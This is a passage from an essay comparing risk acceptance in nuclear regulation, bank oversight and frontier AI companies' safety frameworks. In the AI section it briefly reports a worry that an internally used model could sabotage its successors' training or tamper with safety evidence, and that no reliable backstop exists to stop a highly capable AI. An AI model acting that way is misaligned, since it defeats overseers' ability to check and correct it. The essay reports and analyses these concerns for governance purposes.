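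This reasoning is open to challenge because miners are paid for their risk and can leave, and because dividing their risk by ten is a convention. But anyone can see how the officials arrived at the limit and argue with it. Few people did at the time. A minister told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the guide by July 1988 (Hansard 1988). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) nevertheless still puts the scheme "at the heart" of its decisions.

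### Fukushima and regulatory capture

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Japan had licences, inspectors and safety rules, but its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

In July 2012, an independent inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima disaster on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant (DW, *Japan's 'man-made' disaster*, 2012). The inquiry rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and found that the regulators and the company's managers had "deliberately postponed decisions" or made those that suited them (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). In 2008, for example, TEPCO's own engineers calculated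 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the plant, which was designed for less than 6. The managers asked for further study, and the company gave the regulator the figure four days before the tsunami struck.

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on a company for information, share its aims and expect to work with it for years can come to see problems as it does. Rules can also give a company an excuse to stop thinking. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026) recalls an earlier finding that nuclear operators would defend themselves by saying they had met the government's standards.

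Banks reports in *The Fukushima accident* that the inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "made in Japan". Some critics thought that blaming the national culture let individuals off too lightly. The AEC had hidden awkward evidence for similar reasons in the United States, which also suggests that culture was not the main cause. In 2012 Japan replaced its regulator with a more independent one.

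### A cap on what the industry pays

Reactors also needed insurance. In the 1950s, private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get. But an AEC study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. General Electric said it would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless Congress limited its financial risk.

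Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to private insurance and capped the industry's liability at the total. The NRC notes that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the amount "rather arbitrarily", to avoid giving the companies a blank cheque. The same law made the safety committee's reports public and required hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them to get the insurance.

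The industry has since replaced the government as the main source of compensation. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 per cent for legal costs, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to around $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any losses above that, but the companies would owe nothing more. In 2024 Congress extended the law to 2065.

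Defenders of the Price-Anderson Act say it leaves victims better off. A single utility might go bankrupt long before paying $16 billion, and in a serious accident the law stops it from arguing that it was not at fault. The shared fund also gives every company a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the act's cap on liability, partly because Congress could reasonably think that nobody would build reactors without it.

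Opponents reply that if investors won't build reactors unless someone else bears the worst losses, their refusal may be evidence that the risk is too high. The Japanese government puts the cost of Fukushima at about 23 trillion yen, roughly $150 billion, or nine times the American fund. The value of the cap to the companies is hard to estimate because it depends on the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, while an academic estimate from 1990 was $22 million.

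The act weakens safety incentives less than it first appears to, because a company could never have paid more than it owned. Its clearest fault is that it leaves the largest losses to the public, which was never asked whether it would accept them.

### The American regulator in 2026

A regulator can also be too cautious. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about a year's output from a large reactor. If slow licensing leads people to burn more coal, the delay also causes deaths.

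Congress accepted some of this argument in 2024, when it passed the ADVANCE Act. The law required the NRC to change its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. President Trump went much further in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also required the agency to rewrite its rules, to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation as low as reasonably achievable, and to cut its safety advisory committee, whose warning the AEC hid in 1956, to the legal minimum. The following month Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

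Another order had the Department of Energy authorise some test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. The department also promotes nuclear power, so for those reactors the government has recombined promotion and regulation, which Congress separated in 1974.

*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a July 2026 study by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that the reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warns that further changes could undermine public confidence if they are not carefully targeted. A regulator can make faster decisions and remain independent. Dismissing a commissioner is more serious, because the others may then hesitate to refuse a licence that the White House wants granted.

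### Nuclear weapons

Civil reactors need a licence, a hearing and an evacuation plan, but a president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. The president consults advisers if there is time, proves his or her identity with a code, and gives the order. Land-based missiles could then leave their silos within minutes. Two officers have to act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer but does not check the president's decision. Officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order, but they would have very little time to judge whether an order was legal.

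Defenders of this system usually cite speed. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, so the president might have ten minutes or less to respond, and an enemy who thought a committee would delay the response might be more tempted to attack. This is a reasonable argument for letting one person order retaliation, but not for letting one person start a nuclear war, since a country that plans to strike first can choose when to do it. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and authorised the strike, but Congress has not passed it.

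Most of the people at risk have no connection with any of these governments. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to cause such a famine. But even a much smaller one would kill people in countries that had no nuclear weapons and no part in the war.

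Some of those countries have tried to get a say. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases against the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the others had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three without considering whether those countries had failed to negotiate. In the case against Britain the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

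In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the Netherlands voted against it. The treaty forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and its preamble says the consequences of these weapons "transcend national borders". It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not bind them. Supporters hope that it will gradually make the weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with landmines. Opponents think it puts pressure only on democracies and weakens the deterrence that has kept the peace. So far the treaty has put the objections of many exposed states on record but has not given those states any power to reduce the risk.

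### What carries over to existential risks

The nuclear practice that applies best to AI is licensing before operation, which puts the burden of proof on the builder. But the licence has to come early enough, because an AI model can act while its developers are still training or testing it, whereas a reactor is harmless until someone loads the fuel. The US Atomic Energy Commission's experience with the breeder reactor near Detroit also shows how hard it is to settle safety questions after a company has spent its money.

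Regulators of other technologies could also publish their limits and explain how they chose them, as the British did. They could not simply copy the numbers, because reactor limits are set for the risk to each person. Anyone applying them to a danger that threatens everyone at once would first have to convert them into expected deaths, as Kent did with the limit for radioactive waste.

| Limit on each person's yearly risk | Expected deaths per year among 8 billion people |
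|---|---|
| British maximum, 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British benchmark for new nuclear stations, 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level, 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| American objective for prompt deaths, 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |

A yearly risk at the British maximum would add up to about a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century.

An independent regulator is worth having too, but independence takes more than a separate office. The regulator needs its own experts, the power to refuse approval, and protection for people who use that power. It also has to publish its experts' doubts, which the AEC did only after Congress forced it to.

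Other strengths of nuclear oversight depend on the nature of reactors. Reactors can do only limited harm. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, and even Chernobyl, which had no proper containment building, left most of Europe habitable. Engineers also understand the physics of fission well and can test a valve or a pump thousands of times.

Most importantly, nuclear regulators have accidents to learn from. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years is two and a half times the American benchmark. Counting Fukushima as a single event lowers it to about one per 6,700. Either figure is a useful check on the engineers' calculations, but nobody could have such a figure for human extinction.

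British inspectors faced a small version of this problem when computers began to control reactors. Programs were too complex to test fully, so the inspectors would not accept a claim that any safety software failed less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. They also required a simpler backup that used ordinary wiring and could shut the reactor down by itself. An AI regulator could demand something similar, but nobody yet knows how to build a simple backup that would reliably stop an AI more capable than the people trying to control it.

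## What financial oversight shows

Banks fail far more often than reactors melt down, so financial regulators have had more practice than nuclear inspectors. Even so, before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let the largest banks calculate their own safety margins, which were much too thin. Regulators have since taken back part of that calculation.

When a bank fails, it can harm people who never dealt with it. Other banks may lose the money they lent it. If it sells its assets in a hurry, prices fall, and everyone who owns similar assets is poorer. Nervous banks then stop lending, and a sound business far away may be unable to pay its staff. Economists call the danger of such a breakdown systemic risk. In *The $100 Billion Question* (2010), Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, compared it to pollution from cars, which benefit their drivers but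 pollute the air for everyone. Like the company in the break-even calculation, a bank that weighs only its own gains and losses will take more risk than is good for society.

### How banks came to set their own margins

Banks lend mostly borrowed money. The rest is capital, which belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. A bank with $1,000 billion in assets and $50 billion in capital can lose $50 billion before its lenders lose anything. Owners often prefer less capital because the same profit is then a higher return on their money, so regulators set a minimum.

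In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from the main financial countries, agreed on this rule:

capital ≥ 8% × risk weight × assets

Regulators set the risk weights at 100 per cent for company loans and 50 per cent for most mortgages, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies and $4 for every $100 of mortgages. But all company loans had the same weight, so a bank could earn more by lending to riskier companies without adding any capital.

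To fix this, the committee let banks use their own models. It began in 1996 with the assets that banks hold for trading, and the Basel II agreement of 2004 extended this to loans. National supervisors had to approve each model, but the bank then produced the numbers. Haldane (2013), in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, likened this to marking one's own exams. A large bank went from five risk weights to hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions. Basel II also set lower requirements for banks that used models, to encourage them to manage risk better.

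Among 17 big international banks, the average risk weight fell from over 70 per cent in 1993 to below 40 per cent in 2011. For a bank with $1,000 billion in assets, the 8 per cent rule then gives:

at 70%: 0.08 × 0.70 × 1,000 = $56 billion

at 40%: 0.08 × 0.40 × 1,000 = $32 billion

If a bank's $1 trillion of assets lost 4 per cent of their value, it would survive with more than $40 billion of capital and fail with less. The risk weights used to calculate how much capital banks needed had fallen before the financial crisis. The crisis exposed huge risks that banks had built up over the same years, which suggests that the weights had not fallen because banks chose safer assets. Regulators later asked banks to assess identical portfolios. British banks' risk weights differed by a factor of three to five, and in one international exercise one bank's model required $1 of capital where another's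 required over $1,000.

Basel II's rules for loans came too late to have caused the crisis by themselves. European banks adopted them only in 2007 and 2008, and the big American commercial banks had not yet adopted them. But banks had been using their own models to calculate capital for trading since the late 1990s, and in 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let five investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, do so for the whole firm.

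### Why the models missed the tail

Most trading models produced a figure called value at risk. If a bank's daily value at risk is $10 million at the 99 per cent level, the bank expects to lose less than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. JP Morgan was an early user, and its chairman wanted a report every afternoon on how much the bank could lose if the next day was relatively bad.

The figure contains no information about how bad the hundredth day could be. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, pointed out that an asset can have a value at risk of $1 million whether the most it can lose is $1.1 million or $100 million. They also noted that combining two assets can make the figure jump. Suppose that a loan has a 0.9 per cent chance of losing $100 million. Its value at risk at the 99 per cent level is zero, because the loss is too unlikely to count.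 With two such loans that default independently, the chance of at least one loss is:

1 − 0.991² = 1.8%

The pair therefore has a value at risk of $100 million, although each loan alone appeared to have none. A trader could make a dangerous position look safe just by keeping the chance of disaster below 1 per cent.

Banks also used too little historical data in their models. The rules required only one year of data for trading models, and most banks used one or two. Britain's regulator asked banks to simulate a once-in-25-years recession. In the worst of the 25 years before 2007, the economy shrank by 1.4 per cent, but *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) found that over a much longer history, it shrank by 3.8 per cent in the worst year of a typical 25-year period.

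In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily price changes followed a normal distribution, a loss of just over 7 standard deviations would happen about once in the age of the universe. The obvious explanation is that the model was wrong. As with the collider reports, the tiny probability was only as reliable as the argument used to calculate it.

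A forecast of financial risk changes the risk itself, so a better estimate of past price movements would not have solved everything. Daníelsson and his colleagues contrast this with weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices can make them all sell at once, which pushes prices down further. In October 1998, traders who had made the same bet on the dollar abandoned it together, and the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. *The Turner Review*, a 2009 report by the head of Britain's financial regulator, adds that the danger may be greatest when measured risk is lowest, since low readings encourage banks to take more risk.

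Some bankers knew that their own stress tests were too mild. At a meeting before the crisis, British officials asked why. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run severe ones. In a shock that bad, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

### Rescues and the implicit subsidy

After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, lending between banks almost stopped. Governments put money into the largest banks and promised not to let them fail. Haldane's *Control rights and wrongs* puts this support at about a quarter of the world's annual output at its peak.

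Most of the public support for banks during the 2008 financial crisis was temporary. In 2010 Haldane put the eventual cost of the American rescue at about $100 billion, and the Treasury later recovered more than it had invested in the banks. The recession cost far more. World output in 2009 was about $4 trillion lower than it would have been without the crisis, and Haldane calculated that the total loss would be between $60 trillion and $200 trillion if some of the damage was permanent. Assuming one crisis every 20 years, he estimated that banks would have to pay over $1.5 trillion a year to cover the losses, when the largest global banks were worth only about $1.2 trillion altogether. Borrowers, households and governments also helped to cause the crisis, so it would be unfair to charge banks for all of it.

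The prospect of a rescue also helps banks in good years. In Britain, shareholders of the rescued banks lost heavily, but lenders to some of them lost nothing, as *The implicit subsidy of banks* explains. Lenders who expect the government to protect them charge less interest, and the bank pays nothing for the guarantee. Haldane estimated what this was worth in three steps:

1. Rating agencies gave each bank one grade for its own strength and another that allowed for government help. He took the difference.
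2. He looked up how much less interest borrowers with the higher grade paid.
3. He multiplied that saving by the amount of the bank's debt whose price depended on its rating.

If government help lowers a bank's interest rate by half a percentage point on $1,000 billion of debt, the subsidy is $5 billion a year. Haldane estimated that the subsidy to the five largest British banks averaged over £50 billion a year from 2007 to 2009, roughly equal to British banks' annual profits before the crisis.

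The IMF (2014) supplemented the ratings method with one that uses share prices to estimate what it would cost to insure a bank's debt if no government stood behind it. It then compares this with the actual cost of insurance. Simply comparing the interest paid by large and small banks is less reliable, because large banks may be safer for other reasons. The estimates for the most important global banks were:

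| Region | Saving on interest in 2013, in percentage points | Subsidy in 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 0.15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 0.25–0.60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 0.20–0.60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 0.60–0.90 | $90–300 billion |

The ranges are wide, and some people in the industry argued that the true advantage was very small. The money is also hard to trace. Sowerbutts and Zimmerman (2015), in *Who benefits from the implicit subsidy to ‘too big to fail’ banks?*, think most of it reaches the banks' owners and staff, but say this needs more research. Even a small subsidy does harm if it stops lenders from checking what a bank does with their money.

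### Why the regulators allowed it

The evidence is mixed on whether officials went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them. In 2014 the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests banks were hiring people who understood the rules rather than rewarding leniency. A waiting period before officials can join a bank would still remove the temptation to be lenient.

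Dependence on the industry's expertise is a separate problem, and it can mislead even an official who never wants to leave the regulator. The banks had the data and the people who built the models, and they could pay far more than any government. *The Turner Review* found that the mathematics had become so complex that even the banks' boards struggled to judge the risks. Regulators can reduce this dependence by hiring their own modellers or by using simpler rules. Haldane cites several studies in which the plain ratio of capital to total assets predicted bank failures at least as well as the risk-weighted one. But because the plain ratio treats all assets alike, it may encourage banks to choose the riskiest.

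Officials and bankers also believed the same things. *Turner report published*, a news summary of the review, refers to an "exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets". Alan Greenspan, who had led the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) until 2006, told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief" that banks had not protected their own shareholders. The British officials were aghast when the banker explained why nobody ran severe tests, which suggests they had not knowingly been doing the banks a favour. Of the three possible causes, shared belief is the hardest to remedy. When the Basel Committee invited outside comments on Basel II, Daníelsson and his co-authors warned that it could make crises worse, but the committee still went ahead with internal models.

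### The repairs

After the crisis, the Basel Committee raised the minimum for the best-quality capital and added a surcharge for the largest banks, because their failure would do the most damage. It also introduced a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which banks cannot reduce by using risk models.

In the United States, the Fed began designing the stress tests itself. Each year it imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate what each large bank would lose. Since 2020 the result has helped to determine how much capital the bank needs:

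stress buffer = ratio at the start − lowest ratio in the test + a year's planned dividends

Suppose a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets falls from 13 to 10 per cent in a stress test, and its dividends come to 0.5 per cent of those assets. Its buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.5 per cent. With the basic minimum of 4.5 per cent and a surcharge of, say, 2 per cent, the bank needs a ratio of 10 per cent. If it falls short, it has to limit dividends and bonuses.

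Large banks must write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how the authorities could close them without a public rescue. The biggest must also issue debt that officials can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, so that investors bear the losses.

Governments created bodies to watch the whole financial system, such as the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States. They look for dangers that regulators of individual banks would miss, but they can't always act on what they find. In 2018 the British committee examined how pension funds might have to sell assets if interest rates jumped. It had no direct power over the funds, and in 2022 the Bank had to buy £19 billion of government bonds to stop that kind of sale.

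### What happened in 2023

There is some evidence that the reforms worked. The IMF found that by 2013 the implicit subsidy had fallen in most countries, partly because of the reforms, though investors still thought rescues likely. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Lisa Cook (2026) credits the tests with making large banks more resilient, but she is a Fed governor judging her own institution's work. The large banks came through the 2020 pandemic, but governments and central banks supported the economy so heavily that it is hard to tell how much the reforms helped.

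Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest in the United States, failed in March 2023. It had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and they were trying to take out another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank.

The danger at Silicon Valley Bank was simple, and the Fed's supervisors had noticed parts of it. An internal review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that they had not acted forcefully enough, and that the looser rules for medium-sized banks that followed a 2018 law were also to blame. Under those rules, the bank would not have faced its first stress test until 2024. But outsiders who set a test can also prepare for the wrong disaster. An earlier test might not have caught the problem, because in its 2022 scenario the Fed assumed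 that interest rates would fall.

The government then protected every deposit, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. It did not protect shareholders or bondholders, and it made other banks cover the cost of the uninsured deposits. Private investors therefore bore more of the losses than in 2008, but large depositors learned that the government might save them. Later that month, Switzerland had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, but chose not to use it. Officials feared that an untried procedure would spread the panic, so they arranged a sale to UBS with public guarantees.

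### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since relaxed several of the reforms. In November 2025 they lowered the minimum ratio of capital to total assets for the largest banking groups. According to Barr's *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), this cut the capital required of the groups' banking subsidiaries by $219 billion. But the requirement for the groups as a whole fell by less than 2 per cent, so most of that capital has to stay within the group. Supporters said the old rule discouraged banks from trading safe government bonds.

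The Fed also changed the stress tests, after bank lobby groups sued it in December 2024 for a say in how it designs them. In February 2026 it froze the banks' stress buffers while it worked on the changes. Barr, who is still a governor, dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' latest risks. On 30 September the board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and, from 2028, to average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing their overall level much, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

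Banks reasonably object to stress tests whose rules they cannot see, because a secret model may contain mistakes and a capital requirement that jumps every year makes planning difficult. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that such gaming would turn the tests into "illusory comfort". The Fed could reduce the conflict by publishing its general method and past scenarios while keeping the next scenario secret.

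On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed would soon finish its new capital rules and surcharges for the largest banks (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Six American banks currently face higher surcharges than the Basel rules require, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). Some loosening could therefore still leave American surcharges at or above the international standard. Barr told an audience in June that problems from looser rules would build up over years and might not be visible yet (Bloomberg, 2026, *Fed's Barr Warns of Risks Tied to Looser Wall Street Bank Rules*). If he is right, a few years without visible problems will not show that the changes were safe.

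### When a democracy may delegate

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give authority to unelected officials such as Barr and Bowman. He sees a good reason to do so when politicians will be tempted to break a promise. For example, a government facing an election may want banks to lend freely, leaving its successor to deal with the crash. Tucker would require legislators to give the agency a clear goal, so that the public can tell whether it has succeeded. The agency would have to publish the principles it follows and its reasons for particular decisions. It would also have to leave major choices about society's values, and about who gains and who loses, to elected politicians.

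Interest-rate policy meets these conditions fairly well. The British government, for example, gives the Bank of England a target for inflation, and anyone can check whether the Bank has hit it. Bank safety is harder, because laws usually call for "stability" without saying how often the public should have to endure a crisis. Suppose one level of bank capital would lead to a crisis every 25 years, while a higher level would lead to one every 100 years but make loans more expensive. Economists can estimate those figures, but choosing between the two levels is risk acceptance, and the agency will make that choice if legislators don't. Tucker wants elected politicians to set or approve a standard for how much stress the financial system should withstand.

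The recent loosening meets only some of these conditions. An elected president chose Bowman, the Senate confirmed her, and the Fed published its proposals and reasons. But Congress never decided how much risk of a crisis the new rules should allow, so voters have no standard for judging those rules.

Tucker's conditions suggest a similar division of work for existential risks. Legislators would set the risk threshold, and an independent agency would judge whether a project met it. If the agency also chose the threshold, it would have to decide questions such as how much future people count. But one country's legislature could not accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

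### A rescue needs survivors

The easiest part of financial oversight to apply to existential risks is having an outside body set the tests. That body could decide what a dangerous project must withstand and check the results itself, whereas AI companies today largely set their own thresholds. It should vary its tests to prevent gaming and because the examiners may overlook something.

Limits should also cover the whole system. Before 2008, each bank could look safe even though all of them relied on the same models and markets. Similarly, several AI companies could each stay within a limit while the total risk kept growing, or they could share a flawed safety method that failed at all of them at once.

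Making owners and lenders bear losses is useful for accidents that the company and the courts survive. Regulators could require a company to hold capital in advance, or to let them cancel its debts and withhold executives' bonuses after a serious failure. Investors would then have a reason to ask difficult questions early. But these measures, like fuller disclosure, would do little to make investors more cautious about extinction.

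Much of financial oversight relies on someone being able to step in after a failure. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and had guaranteed its deposits by Sunday evening. A central bank can create money within hours, and even after the 2008 crisis governments could borrow, rewrite the rules and try again. Nobody could step in after human extinction, so any safeguard against it has to work beforehand.

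## Who accepts the risk at AI companies today

In the United States and Europe, a company needs a public body's permission to start a nuclear reactor, but not to train an AI model, use it internally or release it. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, make those decisions themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many of them promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out when they will add safeguards to their models or halt work on them. These frameworks are the best public evidence of who accepts the risk and on what grounds.

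### Who makes the decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the models Anthropic has released and any much riskier ones it uses internally. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

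*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, examines the frameworks of twelve companies. The entries below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks examined in that paper.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust hear afterwards, but must approve if the case depends heavily on comparison with rivals |
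| OpenAI | "Leadership" | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | The framework names nobody |

OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer than an earlier version, which named three councils.

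Using a model internally can be dangerous too, although release attracts the most attention. Anthropic worries that a model with wide access inside an AI company could sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company learns of the danger.

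Outsiders sometimes influence a release. In July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" to its plans during talks with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Altman did not say what the changes were, so the public cannot judge whether they made the models safer.

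### Why a capability threshold is not a risk threshold

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of progress. If, for example, computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

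A company can test roughly what a model is able to do. The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how well its safeguards work and what else could stop an attack. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a deadly pathogen, and that anyone who gets past the safeguards has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of attacks is:

safeguards stop 99%: 1,000 × 1% × 0.1% = 0.01 a year, or one a century

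safeguards stop 90%: 1,000 × 10% × 0.1% = 0.1 a year, or one a decade

The model is equally capable in both cases, but the second case is ten times as dangerous. None of the twelve companies had set a measurable standard for how often its safeguards must work.

In 2024 *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommended that companies decide how much risk they were willing to accept, use that to work out which abilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those abilities. It argued that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable for companies to base each decision on them directly.

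AI companies have mostly not said how much risk they would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept, and xAI has not set any tolerance for losing control of its AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Musk has put the risk of extinction from AI as high as 20 per cent.

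Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims that its developers have missed, is "very unlikely". One reader might take that to mean one in 20 and another one in 10,000. Precise numbers could give false confidence, but without a range, nobody can compare the conclusion with a limit such as Aaronson's 2 per cent.

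### How comparison with rivals lets risk creep up

Some companies judge a model partly by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what rivals' models already pose. Google DeepMind introduced a marginal risk provision in 2025, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little danger.

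That reasoning has some force. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, withholding a similar model protects hardly anyone. The trouble comes when every company reasons the same way. Suppose that the models on the market carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that each company allows itself to raise the current level by a tenth. After 25 releases, the risk is:

1% × 1.1²⁵ = 10.8%

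No company has broken its rule, but the total risk is almost 11 times as high.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that organisations in other fields normally set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then assess the risk and compare it with those criteria. They warn that some emerging practices in frontier AI may undermine this process. A standard based on rivals' models does undermine it, because the criterion loosens whenever a rival does something more dangerous.

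If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what competitors already pose, its current policy requires it to publish the comparison and to say so when the absolute risk is significant. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report if the comparison plays a major role in it. These rules make a gradual rise in accepted risk easier to see, but they don't limit it.

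### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". The median company scored 18 per cent. Anthropic had the highest score at 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest at 8.

The lowest scores include several on the questions that matter most for risk acceptance.

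| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | No company had one |
| Outside guidance or public input on the tolerance | Nearly every company scored 0%; the best scored 10% |
| A firm policy to halt if safeguards fall short | No company scored above 50% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Only Anthropic scored above 25% |
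| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | Every company scored 0% |

In Seoul, the companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but their frameworks contain almost no evidence of such input.

A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so many of the gaps are a matter of choice. In governance, for example, companies can use boards and risk officers, as banks do, and the best existing practices would score 75 per cent against a median of 20. Measuring AI risk is harder, and there the best practices would score only 39 per cent.

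The study has several limits. The researchers graded documents, so a careful company that publishes little could score badly. A company can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the safety document it had committed to publish. The criteria come from SaferAI's own earlier work and set a deliberately high standard. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other reviewers score some companies quite differently. One gave Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI gave it 21 per cent.

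None of this does much to weaken the finding about public input. A company might have a good unpublished system for securing its computers, but it could hardly consult the public without that becoming known.

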